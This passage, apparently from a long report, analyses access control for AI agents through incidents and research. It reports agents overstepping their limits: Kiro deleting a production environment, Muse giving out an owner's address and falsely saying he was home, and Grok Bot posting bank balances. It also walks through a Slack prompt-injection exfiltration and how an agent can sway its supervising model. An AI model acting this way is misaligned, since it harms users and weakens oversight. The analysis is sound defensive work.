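| Permissions | Amazon treated the agent as an extension of the engineer, with the same permissions | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" | Largely |
| Second person's approval | Normally required, but not in this case | Made peer review mandatory afterwards | Apparently |
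| Scale | One employee called the outages "small" | One service, in one of 39 regions | Largely |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure | Unclear |
| Deletion of the environment | Kiro's decision | Not mentioned in the published reply | Unclear |
| Cause | Engineers let an agent act without intervention | "User error", specifically a misconfigured role | No |
| Second incident | Another outage, involving Amazon Q Developer | "Entirely false" that it affected AWS | No |

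Amazon's answers about the second incident differed slightly. According to The Decoder, Amazon said the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which does not rule out an effect on an internal one. Amazon's published reply denied any effect on AWS.

Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and the one who called the outages "entirely foreseeable" sounds like someone with a grievance about how Amazon was introducing the tools. Amazon had an obvious interest in clearing Kiro of blame, because it sells the product by subscription and, as Engadget notes, had set a goal for 80% of its developers to use it weekly.

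Both accounts of the incident fit the access-control view well, because in neither did the agent need to break into anything. With a separate identity and a narrow maintenance role, Kiro probably couldn't have deleted the environment. A check on each call could have refused the deletion, and a second engineer might have questioned it. Amazon's remedies were of the same kind. It says it added "numerous safeguards", and the public accounts name two: mandatory peer review for access to production, and staff training.

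Amazon says Kiro requests authorization before taking any action unless the user configures it otherwise. The engineer may have turned this safeguard off, or may have approved the plan without understanding what it would do. It is unclear from the public accounts which happened, but the difference matters to any company relying on the same default.

### User error and agent error

The outage required both a user error and an AI error, although Amazon called it "user error, not AI error." Kiro decided to delete the environment, and its role was broad enough to allow it. With a narrower role, the attempt would have produced an error message. The excessive role had presumably done no harm before, and it would have done none this time if Kiro had made a better decision.

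"User error" is also vague about who made the error. The engineer who started the task, the administrator who set up the role and the managers who hadn't made peer review mandatory may have been different people. The Decoder thinks that blaming the user is hard to reconcile with adding safeguards only afterwards. That criticism is fair if the user is the engineer, but weaker if Amazon means that its access controls were wrong, as the rest of its statement describes.

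Amazon is right that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same damage with the same role, but they may not have been equally likely to. The chance of such an accident on a given task is roughly the chance that the role is too broad, multiplied by the chance that whoever holds it uses the extra access destructively. Suppose one role in 20 is too broad, and a person with such a role does something destructive on one task in 10,000. The company can then expect an accident on one task in 200,000. If an agent with such a role does something destructive on one task in 1,000, the rate rises to one in 20,000.

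These figures are invented, but they illustrate what Amazon would have to establish before calling the AI's involvement a coincidence. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no comparison. According to the NIST post, agents work faster than people and may try several unexpected routes to a goal, which is a reason to expect a difference in how often mistakes happen.

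The same calculation also supports the case for access control. Without improving the agent, the company in the example could bring the agent's accident rate back down to the human rate by reducing the share of over-broad roles from one in 20 to one in 200. If it eliminated those roles, accidents of this type would stop.

Amazon has run cloud services for two decades and offers its own language for writing access policies, Cedar, yet it left a role on a production service broader than anyone intended. Most companies that deploy agents have less practice with access control than Amazon, so they should assume that some of their own roles are too broad as well.

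## The case that permissions alone are not enough

Critics of relying on access control are concerned about agents that do harm using only permissions they ought to have. The Cost Explorer outage is a poor argument for their view, because Kiro probably couldn't have caused it with a narrower role.

### Permissions that combine

Suppose a company runs two agents. A support agent reads customers' records and writes summaries of common complaints to a shared folder. A newsletter agent looks through the folder for ideas and emails thousands of people outside the company. Each agent needs the access it has. But if the support agent copies one customer's medical details into a summary, the newsletter agent may send them to everyone on the list. Someone who reviews the agents one at a time will find nothing wrong, because neither agent can both read the records and email outsiders.

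*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such combinations in advance. Least privilege limits what each agent can access, and least autonomy also limits what it could bring about through other agents. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats a message channel as allowing influence in both directions, since even a reply can carry hidden instructions.

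An agent's effective autonomy is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others:

E(U) = A(U) ∪ A(V₁) ∪ … ∪ A(Vₖ)

A(U) is the set of actions that agent U may take, and V₁ to Vₖ are the agents it can influence. The support agent's effective autonomy therefore includes emailing outsiders. Parisel takes the union of everyone's permissions to describe the worst a chain of agents could do together, whereas Tallam's delegation formula takes the intersection to describe what the chain should be allowed to do.

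Most agents in a large company can influence some other agent, so Parisel counts only links that reach far enough across the organisation. The distance between two permitted actions is

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth, in a tree of the company's units, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F runs from 1 to 2 with their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, two highly sensitive resources in the same part of the finance department are about 0.014 apart. If one is in finance and the other in engineering, the distance is about 0.22. The company chooses a threshold, and a link through a shared resource counts if the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read reaches it.

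A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance, the company has explicitly allowed every link that counts, and no two agents form what Parisel calls collusion. Collusion in this sense doesn't require bad intent. It covers an agent that influences another whose access it also approves, an agent that influences the approver of its own access, and influence that brings together areas the company wants to keep apart.

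A program can check all this easily, but a human reviewer could not. Twenty agents with 30 permissions each give at most 342,000 ordered pairs of actions to compare.

Parisel also proves that a finding of collusion never disappears when the company lowers the threshold or considers a larger group of agents. Adding a third agent to check on two others therefore doesn't clear the pair. However, a company can make a finding disappear by raising the threshold, without changing what the agents can do. Parisel asks companies to record the threshold they chose and why.

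Parisel reports no experiments, so nobody knows how many false alarms the method would raise in a real company. The model also leaves out time and the order of steps, so it can show that a harmful combination is within an agent's reach but can't recognise a harmful sequence as it happens. Its inputs are all facts about permissions and how the company is organised, so a supporter of access control could adopt the whole method as a better kind of permission review. Parisel presents it as an addition to access control, so the disagreement is smaller than it first looks.

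### Approving access for someone else

An agent can also affect data that it has no permission to open. In another of Parisel's examples, one agent requests access to a restricted item and writes evidence to a review queue. A second agent reads the evidence and decides whether to approve the request. The deciding agent can't open the item, so a review of its access to sensitive data might rate it harmless. But anyone who can mislead the deciding agent can get the item opened, and the requesting agent writes the evidence used for the decision. Parisel's test flags the pair even though both agents stay well within their individual limits.

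The method finds the link between the two agents partly by luck. The link reaches the threshold because the deciding agent can also read a deployment policy in engineering, which isn't part of the approval. Without that permission, the score would fall from about 0.22 to 0.05 and the finding would disappear, though the requesting agent could mislead the deciding agent just as easily. The method is better at finding influence that crosses departments than at finding a manipulated approval within one department.

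An AI agent can also cause a data leak by giving bad advice to someone who believes it and has the permissions to act on it. In March, Down (2026) reported in *Meta AI agent's instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees* that a Meta employee had asked for guidance and an AI agent had told an engineer to take steps that exposed a large amount of user and company data to some of the staff. Meta confirmed the leak. Stricter limits on the agent's access would not have prevented it, because the engineer made the change.

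### Right permission, wrong use

In October 2026 the tech founder and investor Shane Mac wrote that an AI agent had posted the balances of his personal bank account in his company's Slack, under his name. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) identifies the agent as Grok Bot, a product of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. The message, a "monthly financial audit", went to the executive team's channel. It itemised the cost of a home gym that Mac was building in a barn, including the septic tank drains. When Mac complained, the bot accepted the blame and offered to delete the post.

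Nobody had attacked the system. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, connects the leak to Mac's agents sharing one cloud computer. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, blames a mix-up over chat names in *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026). Both explanations could be true. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) advertises both the shared computer and the bots' ability to sign in to the tools their user already has. If the bots also share logins, access that a user sets up for one bot's job may be available to all of them.

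Each step would have passed a permission check, because Mac had connected the bank account and Mac's Slack account could post in the executive channel. Slack could not detect that Mac would never have wanted to post the message.

Supporters of access control can reasonably reply that this agent had more access than it needed. An agent that reviews someone's household spending has no obvious need to post in an executive channel, and giving each agent a separate identity might have prevented this.

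That reply is less convincing in the case of Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Muse struck a deal without asking and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse sent a message from Robb's account saying "Yep, I'm here!" Robb wasn't there and knew nothing about the sale. *Muse Said He Was Home*, from Chatbots Behaving Badly, adds that Robb had supplied the address as the pickup location and given Muse permission to deal with buyers.

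An agent that arranges pickups eventually has to give a buyer the address, so Robb couldn't have withheld permission to share it without taking back part of the job. The mistake was that Muse disclosed the address before Robb had agreed to a sale. Companies will face the same problem whenever an agent needs a secret to do its work. For example, an agent that negotiates with suppliers should know the highest price the company will pay but never reveal it to them.

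These two anecdotes about personal agents don't show how common such mistakes are, but they don't seem to be unique. According to internal Meta posts described in Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), Muse had sent users chats apparently meant for other people.

### Willison's three conditions

An attacker can exploit the same weakness. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison warned against combining three abilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to content that an outsider could have written, and a way to send data out. A prompt injection can get an agent with all three to fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Each ability is ordinary, and an assistant that reads and answers email has all of them.

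Data can leave a system by a route that is hard to spot. Willison (2024) describes an attack on Slack's AI search found by the security firm PromptArmor. The attacker posts an instruction in a public channel. Later, a user asks the AI for a secret key stored in the user's private channel. The AI answers with a fake error message and a link that invites the user to log in again. The link contains the key, so clicking on it sends the key to the attacker's server. The AI has no permission to send anything outside Slack, and it only writes the link. Some chat programs fetch link previews automatically, which sends the key without a click.

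Slack told PromptArmor that information in the demonstration came from a public channel. This was correct as a statement about permissions, but Willison took it as a sign that Slack had not yet understood the problem. The public channel mattered because the attacker's instruction came in through it.

In 2025, Willison advised against giving an agent all three abilities. This advice is simple to apply, since removing any one of them breaks the attack, but it rules out much of what companies want from agents. It also doesn't help with cases like Mac's, where the agent made the mistake by itself.

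### Tracking where data may go

Access-control researchers reply that a company can also control what happens to data after an agent has read it. This is called information-flow control, and Dorothy Denning formalized it mathematically in 1976. Each piece of data carries a label, and a rule determines where data with that label may go. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the restrictions on both apply to the result.

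Labels can also record whether data came from a source the company trusts. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information an agent may use in a decision from a source with the authority to make that decision. For example, an agent can use a supplier's email to find out what the supplier charged, but the email shouldn't determine who receives the company's accounts.

Suppose an agent prepares a spending report for an outside auditor, using payment records and an email from a supplier. Only the finance team and the auditor may read the records. Any employee may read the email, and so may the auditor, but the company doesn't trust its contents. The readers allowed for the report are those allowed for both sources:

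readers(report) = readers(records) ∩ readers(email) = finance team and auditor

The software around the agent then checks every attempt to send something:

| What the agent tries to do | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send the report to the auditor's address in the company directory | Allowed | The auditor may read both sources, and the address comes from a trusted one |
| Send a copy to an address given in the supplier's email | Blocked | Untrusted text may not choose a recipient |
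| Post the report in the sales channel | Blocked | Sales staff may not read the payment records |
| Tell the sales director that total spending rose by 4% | Blocked | The figure comes from the payment records |

The agent has permission to send email and post in Slack throughout. If the bank balance had carried a label allowing only Mac to read it, the same check would have stopped Mac's agent, whatever the reason for its mistake.

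The last row of the table shows the drawback. The sales director could probably have had that figure on request, but it keeps the label of the records it came from, even in a one-line message. Somebody has to write a rule that releases totals, or approve the message by hand. The agent would also get stuck if the auditor really did change address and the agent learned of it by email. As an agent reads from more sources over a long task, fewer and fewer people may see the result.

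Language models make this worse because they mix everything they read, so it is safest to assume that any output could depend on any input. One solution is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system, CaMeL, in which one model writes a plan using only the user's request. An interpreter carries out the plan and tracks the labels, while a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. A company with stricter rules about who may read what should expect a larger drop.

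Labels must also stay attached to data as it moves between systems. Zhou and Zhang note that a limit on who may receive a document must still apply after an agent passes it to another agent or tool. An agent that clicks through websites on its own computer, as Grok Bot does, can easily copy text to a place where nothing tracks the label.

Some harm involves no forbidden flow of data. The statement "Yep, I'm here!" was false, so it disclosed nothing private. A label also wouldn't have kept Muse from accepting an offer that Robb hadn't seen.

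### Training agents to use permissions well

Companies that develop models try to handle such cases by training the agent to behave sensibly within its permissions. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

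Mac's case shows that instructions don't cover every situation. Hardly anyone would think to tell an assistant not to post their bank balance to their colleagues, and a company could not list every instruction of this kind. A human assistant wouldn't need to be told. An agent with the same judgement would handle cases that no permission, label or rule anticipated, without blocking legitimate work.

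It is hard to know whether an agent has that judgement. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This matters to companies deploying an agent, because the vendor has probably never tested it in their systems. An agent that handles confidential email well in the vendor's evaluations may be careless with the same information in a purchasing system the company built.

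Even an explicit instruction may not be enough. Chatbots Behaving Badly reports that Robb told Muse to stop sharing the address, then tested it with friends' help, and Muse gave the address out again. An apology afterwards, like the one from Mac's bot, is also weak evidence of what the agent will do next time, because language models produce apologies readily.

For this reason developers also recommend supervision, in which a person or another model watches the agent and can step in. Supervision can catch the misuse of a properly granted permission, provided the supervisor knows enough about the situation. A "monthly financial audit" in an executive channel looks like normal business, so a supervisor would have had to notice that the money was Mac's own.

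A supervising model can monitor far more actions than a person can, but it brings back the problem of the deciding agent. If it approves another agent's actions based on what that agent writes, that agent can influence its decisions, and Parisel's test would flag the pair if the link between them reached far enough. A company can reduce this risk by having the supervising model check the systems directly, for example by looking up who belongs to a Slack channel, instead of relying on the agent's account of what it is doing.

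## The case against vendors holding the access

A company can supervise an agent only where it can see what the agent does. When a vendor supplies the agent, the vendor's servers often hold the access tokens for the company's systems, along with copies of what the agent has read. Critics object that anyone who breaks into the vendor can use those tokens, and that the company has little way of checking what the vendor does with its data.

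### Opet's letter to suppliers

Patrick Opet, JPMorgan Chase's chief information security officer, complained publicly about the bank's own suppliers roughly eighteen months before the bank refused outside agents access to customers' accounts. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (2025), he argued that software rented over the internet was eroding a boundary companies had long kept around their internal systems.

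In the older arrangement, outsiders' requests reached a website or other outer layer that companies deliberately kept separate from the databases behind it. An OAuth grant, by contrast, can connect an outside service directly to a company's email. Opet gives the example of an AI calendar-optimisation service with read-only access to corporate email. The service may save time, but an attacker who compromises it can read the company's confidential messages.

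Opet objects on technical grounds that these connections merge the check on who is asking with the check on what they may do, so a token alone is enough to get in. He also objects to providers gaining privileged access without customers' explicit consent, and to providers' own suppliers, which a customer may not know about. In the three years before the letter, incidents at JPMorgan's providers had forced the bank to isolate some of them.

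Opet asked for secure default settings and for continuous evidence that a provider's controls work, instead of relying on annual compliance checks. Some vendors agreed about the problem. *From Risk to Resilience*, a software provider's reply in TechRadar, agrees that criminals have turned to vendors as large businesses have strengthened their own defences.

The letter ends by urging customers to reject such connections until providers offer something better. JPMorgan has the buying power to do that, but a firm of fifty people that refuses a vendor's standard terms will probably have to do without the product. Common standards would help the small firm more, because it wouldn't have to negotiate them. In IBM's *The software supply chain was always vulnerable*, Dinesh Nagarajan of IBM Consulting says vendors should adopt standardised controls.

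### The access that agents require

Meredith Whittaker, president of Signal, the non-profit behind the encrypted messaging app, objects to the amount of access agents need, whoever supplies them. In a talk with Signal's Udbhav Tiwari, transcribed in Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*, Whittaker argues that an agent can't work without data about its user's circumstances, so limiting that data also limits the agent. Asking for consent at every step doesn't solve this, because a system that keeps stopping to ask is hardly an agent. Whittaker compares consenting once, at the start, to letting five men in to fix the plumbing on condition that they get a copy of the keys and can let in anyone they like.

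The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* reports Whittaker's response to a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, that the company's Copilot assistant would do people's Christmas shopping after listening in on family group chats. Whittaker said Copilot would need things including a credit card, a browser, a calendar, a home address, Signal messages and the ability to write to siblings on the user's behalf, and that this would amount to "a kind of a backdoor" for Signal.

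End-to-end encryption makes a message unreadable between the sender's device and the recipient's, but both devices have to show it as ordinary text. An agent with enough access to either device can read it there. Tiwari's example is Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the text in a searchable database on the user's computer. After heavy criticism, Microsoft delayed the feature, made it optional and required a fingerprint or face login to use it. Tiwari replies that malware can still easily extract the text once the user has logged in.

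Companies can design assistants with less access. According to *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025), Meta says its assistant can't read messages unless users explicitly send them to it. Such an assistant can summarise a conversation on request, but it can't notice a fault report by itself, and that ability was one of the main attractions of putting Devin in Slack.

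Whittaker leads an organisation whose messaging product depends on keeping messages private from outsiders, and talks mostly about phones and personal computers. The argument is strongest for a general assistant that might need access to anything. It is weaker for an agent with a single job, such as rebuilding database indexes, which doesn't require reading payroll data.

Whittaker (2026), in *Open Source*, says that an organisation can't be trustworthy unless others can scrutinise what it does. Signal publishes its code, and outside researchers regularly look for faults in it. Customers of a closed agent can't inspect its code. Publishing it would only partly address their concerns, because the code wouldn't show what the vendor does with data it has already stored.

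### The Vercel breach

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. Its breach in April 2026 began with an AI product that Vercel had never bought.

In June 2025 Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose agents helped people make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. One feature let the agents act in a user's other applications through a third-party service. According to Context.ai's statement of 19 April, *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which covered the employee's account in Google Workspace, Google's mail and document service for businesses. Context.ai adds that Vercel's own settings appear to have allowed an employee to grant such broad access.

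Trend Micro traces the intrusion to malware that infected Context.ai in about February 2026. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. A copied token keeps working after a server is shut down, until the token expires or someone revokes it.

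The attacker used a stolen token to take over the employee's Google Workspace account. According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attacker then used the Google account to get into the employee's Vercel account, moved from there into Vercel's internal systems, and decrypted some of its customers' environment variables. Environment variables are settings that a program reads as it runs, and they often include database passwords and keys to other services.

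Vercel let customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading it back. The attacker got variables without that mark. Vercel calls these "non-sensitive", but they could still contain passwords and keys, and Vercel told customers to treat any that did as potentially exposed. Some of those customers therefore had to replace their credentials because of an AI product they may never have heard of. Wiz, a security company, calls this a double supply chain attack.

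Vercel first identified "a limited subset" of customers and later a small number of additional accounts, but gave no figure in its bulletin. It closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after its first notice.

The two companies agree on the sequence of events but differ in emphasis. Vercel's bulletin starts from the compromise of Context.ai and leaves out the "Allow All" grant, while Context.ai points to Vercel's settings. No agent did anything wrong in either account. The danger came from the standing access the agent's vendor held. IT Brief UK notes that such connections often persist long after setup and that central security teams mostly can't see them.

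Supporters of access control can fairly say that Vercel should have blocked the grant or limited it to a few files, which would have protected Vercel and, in turn, its customers. But the customers couldn't change Vercel's settings and probably had no way of knowing about the connection.

### Salesloft Drift

Thieves had already used the same method on a larger scale in August 2025. Many companies had connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales, to their Salesforce records. The Hacker News (2025) reports that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June. The intruder downloaded material from the company's code repositories, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' OAuth tokens.

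From 8 to 18 August the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the main aim was to find more credentials. Support staff and customers sometimes paste passwords and keys to other cloud services into help requests, and the attacker searched the stolen records for them.

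The number of victims depends on what one counts. Google analyst Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that the company knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations" (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". In September, The Hacker News counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact. The true number is probably well above 22, because companies have little reason to disclose that they were affected, but Google's figure includes organisations that may have lost nothing.

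Salesloft's early account was also too reassuring. Salesloft indicated, based on the data it had then, that the campaign had not affected customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. CyberScoop later reported that Salesloft still hadn't explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account.

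A customer's risk grows with each vendor it connects. Suppose a company has given access tokens to 40 vendors, and each vendor has a 1% chance of having them stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about one in three. The 1% is invented, but few companies know the real figure, or even how many vendors their employees have connected.

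### A dispute over unpublished work

After a theft, investigators can at least search the logs of the systems the thief entered. But a customer who wants to know whether the vendor itself has used confidential material has to rely mainly on what the vendor says, as a dispute in 2026 showed.

On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had been working together on closely related problems for almost a year. The two mathematicians had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, extensively, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes both sides' statements.

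Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt on the problem after the company had received information about the pair's work. The two had been putting all their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. Buckmaster says that OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, and that the company did not respond when asked again about training. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that Buckmaster also questioned whether OpenAI had pursued a research direction it had learned about from the pair's work.

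OpenAI agrees that rumours prompted its effort, which began on 1 September. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it, that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem, and that the proofs differ significantly. It called it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but said it "cannot rule out" the possibility. Popular AI (2026) notes in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that no evidence proves the private work trained the model.

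Training on data is harder to trace than looking it up. When a model or an employee opens a customer's files, the vendor's systems can record the access for an investigator to read. In training, the developer uses material from many sources to adjust the numbers that make up the model, and nobody can tell from the finished model which user an idea came from. An investigator would have to search the training data instead, and de-identified data no longer includes the user's name.

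The dispute doesn't show that OpenAI misused anyone's work. Capable teams that study the same question with similar tools may well reach similar results. Willison also suggests that a rumour may now be enough for others to find a solution, because anyone who hears that one exists can set agents to look for it. A contract term about data wouldn't protect against that.

Customers still have reason to worry, because OpenAI held the records that might settle the matter and was also competing with the two mathematicians. Mills asks what happens when the company that supplies researchers' tools can also compete with them using vastly more resources. OpenAI said its effort involved roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. A software firm that lets a vendor's agent read its product plans is in a similar position if the vendor might sell a competing product.

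### What vendors offer in reply

Vendors say that customers can get binding terms on data, reports from independent auditors and control over their own settings, so they don't have to rely on trust.

According to Mills, OpenAI says that it doesn't train on enterprise customers' inputs or outputs by default, and that users of personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. Some vendors also offer no-retention terms, under which they delete prompts and answers after handling a request, so the data can't later be stolen from them. But training and retention terms normally depend on the account, so an employee who pastes company code into a personal account may put it under personal terms, whatever the company has negotiated.

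Contract terms that bar a vendor from training on customer data or retaining it would probably not have prevented the Drift or Vercel breaches, because the thieves used tokens. A vendor whose agent works while the user is away has to keep a token somewhere. If a vendor breaks its terms on data, what the customer can recover also depends on the rest of the contract, including any liability cap.

An audit gives a customer some evidence that the vendor keeps its promises. American software vendors usually get a SOC 2 audit, which follows criteria published by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. The vendor describes its system and its controls, such as limits on who may open customers' data, and an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls suit their purpose on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether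 they worked over a period of months.

An auditor sees internal records that customers don't see. For example, if a vendor says its researchers can't open customers' transcripts, an auditor can check the researchers' permissions and a sample of the access logs.

But a SOC 2 report leaves out a lot. The vendor decides which of its systems the audit covers, so a report on its enterprise product may not apply to its consumer product. The auditor tests samples from a past period and can't promise that nobody has broken in since. The vendor may also exclude its own suppliers, which are the ones Opet worries about. And the audit doesn't ordinarily trace which material went into a model's training, so a clean report would not have settled Buckmaster's question. To find out, a customer would need the right to send in an examiner with access to the training data.

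The vendors' point about settings is partly right. An administrator can stop employees from connecting unapproved applications to their work accounts, and Context.ai could reasonably expect a technology company to have done so. But most people leave settings as they find them, so the vendor's defaults matter a great deal. Some of Vercel's customers hadn't marked their passwords as sensitive, though they could have. Since the breach, Vercel has introduced what it calls "stronger defaults" for these variables, much as Opet had asked all providers to do in his letter a year earlier.

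Opet also recommends confidential computing, in which special hardware shields data from the operator of the machine that processes it. Apple takes a related approach in Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models on Apple's own chips in its data centres, with trusted security hardware. *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026) presents it as Apple's way of giving an assistant the raw data of someone's life while keeping that data private. If such hardware works as designed, it protects data from a curious vendor better than a promise does, but it can't detect whether the agent is using its access sensibly.

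### Running a model in-house

A company can go further and avoid the vendor's servers by downloading a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and running the model on its own machines. Whittaker criticizes much of what people say about open AI models but accepts that running one in-house may be necessary for confidentiality.

When a company holds the access itself, the documents, prompts and tokens stay with the company, and no vendor can train on them. A thief who breaks into one supplier also can't collect the tokens of several hundred customers at once. For example, Context.ai says that the intrusion did not affect its enterprise product, which runs in customers' own environments. This is the vendor's own account, but it is plausible, since an intruder in Context.ai's cloud would have found few customer tokens there if customers kept them on their own systems.

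In exchange, the company has to pay for the hardware, keep the software up to date and guard the tokens itself. A small firm may do this work worse than a specialist would. The company also gives up the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which those companies don't offer for download. Whittaker adds that downloadable models don't reduce the dominance of the few firms with enough data and computing power to train them.

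Software that runs locally isn't always private. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs and takes actions on its user's computer. Such an agent may still send what it reads to a model on a vendor's servers, so a company has to check where both the agent and the model run. Krebs on Security also warns that such assistants make it harder to tell a trusted co-worker from an insider threat.

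Moving the model in-house does not prevent the agent's own mistakes. An in-house agent with Kiro's permissions could still delete a production environment. It could also follow an instruction hidden in a supplier's email, or post private figures in the wrong channel. The company would have all the logs of what happened, but it might have nobody else to claim against.

### Four questions that divide the positions

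A company needs to answer four questions to choose between broad access, restriction, access control, supervision and stricter terms for vendors. People who favour different policies mostly expect different answers.

| Question | A favourable answer | An unfavourable answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can a company fit an agent's permissions to each task? | Supports relying on access control | Leaves a choice between granting too much and refusing useful work |
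| Do agents stay within the limits people set? | Supports broad access | Supports restriction, or close supervision |
| Can people approve, trace, stop and undo what agents do? | Makes broad access less costly when it goes wrong | Supports keeping agents to low-risk tasks |
| Does whoever could have prevented the damage pay for it? | Makes it safer to let vendors hold access | Supports keeping access in-house, or withholding it |

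The answers affect one another. A company that can undo most mistakes can tolerate a less reliable agent. Who pays matters most for damage that nobody can undo, such as the disclosure of a secret.

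## Whether permissions can be fitted to each task

Companies usually give employees permissions by role, although least privilege has long been the stated ideal. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) argues that companies settled for roles because fitting permissions to each task would take too much work. Someone would have to read every assignment, decide what it required, change the employee's permissions and later change them back. An agent's task usually arrives in writing, so a program could read it and choose the permissions before the agent starts.

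Roles leave a lot of access unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a Microsoft analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. It also describes a coding assistant that a user connects to GitHub with an older kind of token. The assistant can then use around 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in any repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. A narrower token would cover that job, but the next job might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. The user can either issue a new token for each job or leave the broad one in place.

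### Over-grant and under-grant rates

A system that fits permissions to tasks can grant too much or too little, so judging it requires at least two numbers. The over-grant rate is the share of tasks for which the agent gets at least one permission it doesn't need. The under-grant rate is the share for which it lacks at least one permission it needs.

Suppose a company has 15 permissions and a task needs 3 of them: reading the issue tracker, reading the code and opening a pull request. The agent's standing role grants 9, including these 3. A system that sets permissions for each task grants only 4, but leaves out permission to open the pull request.

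| | Standing role | Task-level system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions granted | 9 | 4 |
| Needed permissions granted | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Unneeded permissions granted | 6 | 2 |
| Over-grant on this task? | Yes | Yes |
| Under-grant on this task? | No | Yes |
| Can the agent finish? | Yes | No |

The task-level system cuts the unneeded permissions from 6 to 2, but the agent can't finish the task. The over-grant rate doesn't reflect the reduction, because it counts both systems as over-granting here. A company therefore also needs to know how many unneeded permissions the agent gets, and preferably how dangerous they are.

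Measuring the total access removed can instead make a task-level system look better than it is, since a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The role withholds 6 of the 15 permissions and the task-level system withholds 11, but the task needed one of those 11.

### A test on a fictional company

Noyan tested task-level permissions on 600 written tasks released two months earlier, in July, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026). The two papers have the same sole author and use the same data, so they shouldn't count as independent support for the idea.

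A language model invented the tasks for TechCorp, a fictional software company with six departments. In a separate step, a language model labelled each task with the smallest set of permissions it needed, chosen from 15 that included reading Slack, querying the database and emailing people outside the company. Most tasks needed two to four.

One reviewer relabelled 60 of the tasks without seeing the model's answers and disagreed with at least one label on 20 of them. The same reviewer then settled the disagreements, deciding for the model in ten cases and against it in eight, and judging two ambiguous. After this review, the model's labels were entirely right for 85% of the sample. If the other tasks are similar, about one in seven has at least one doubtful label, and some apparent errors in the later test may be errors in the labels.

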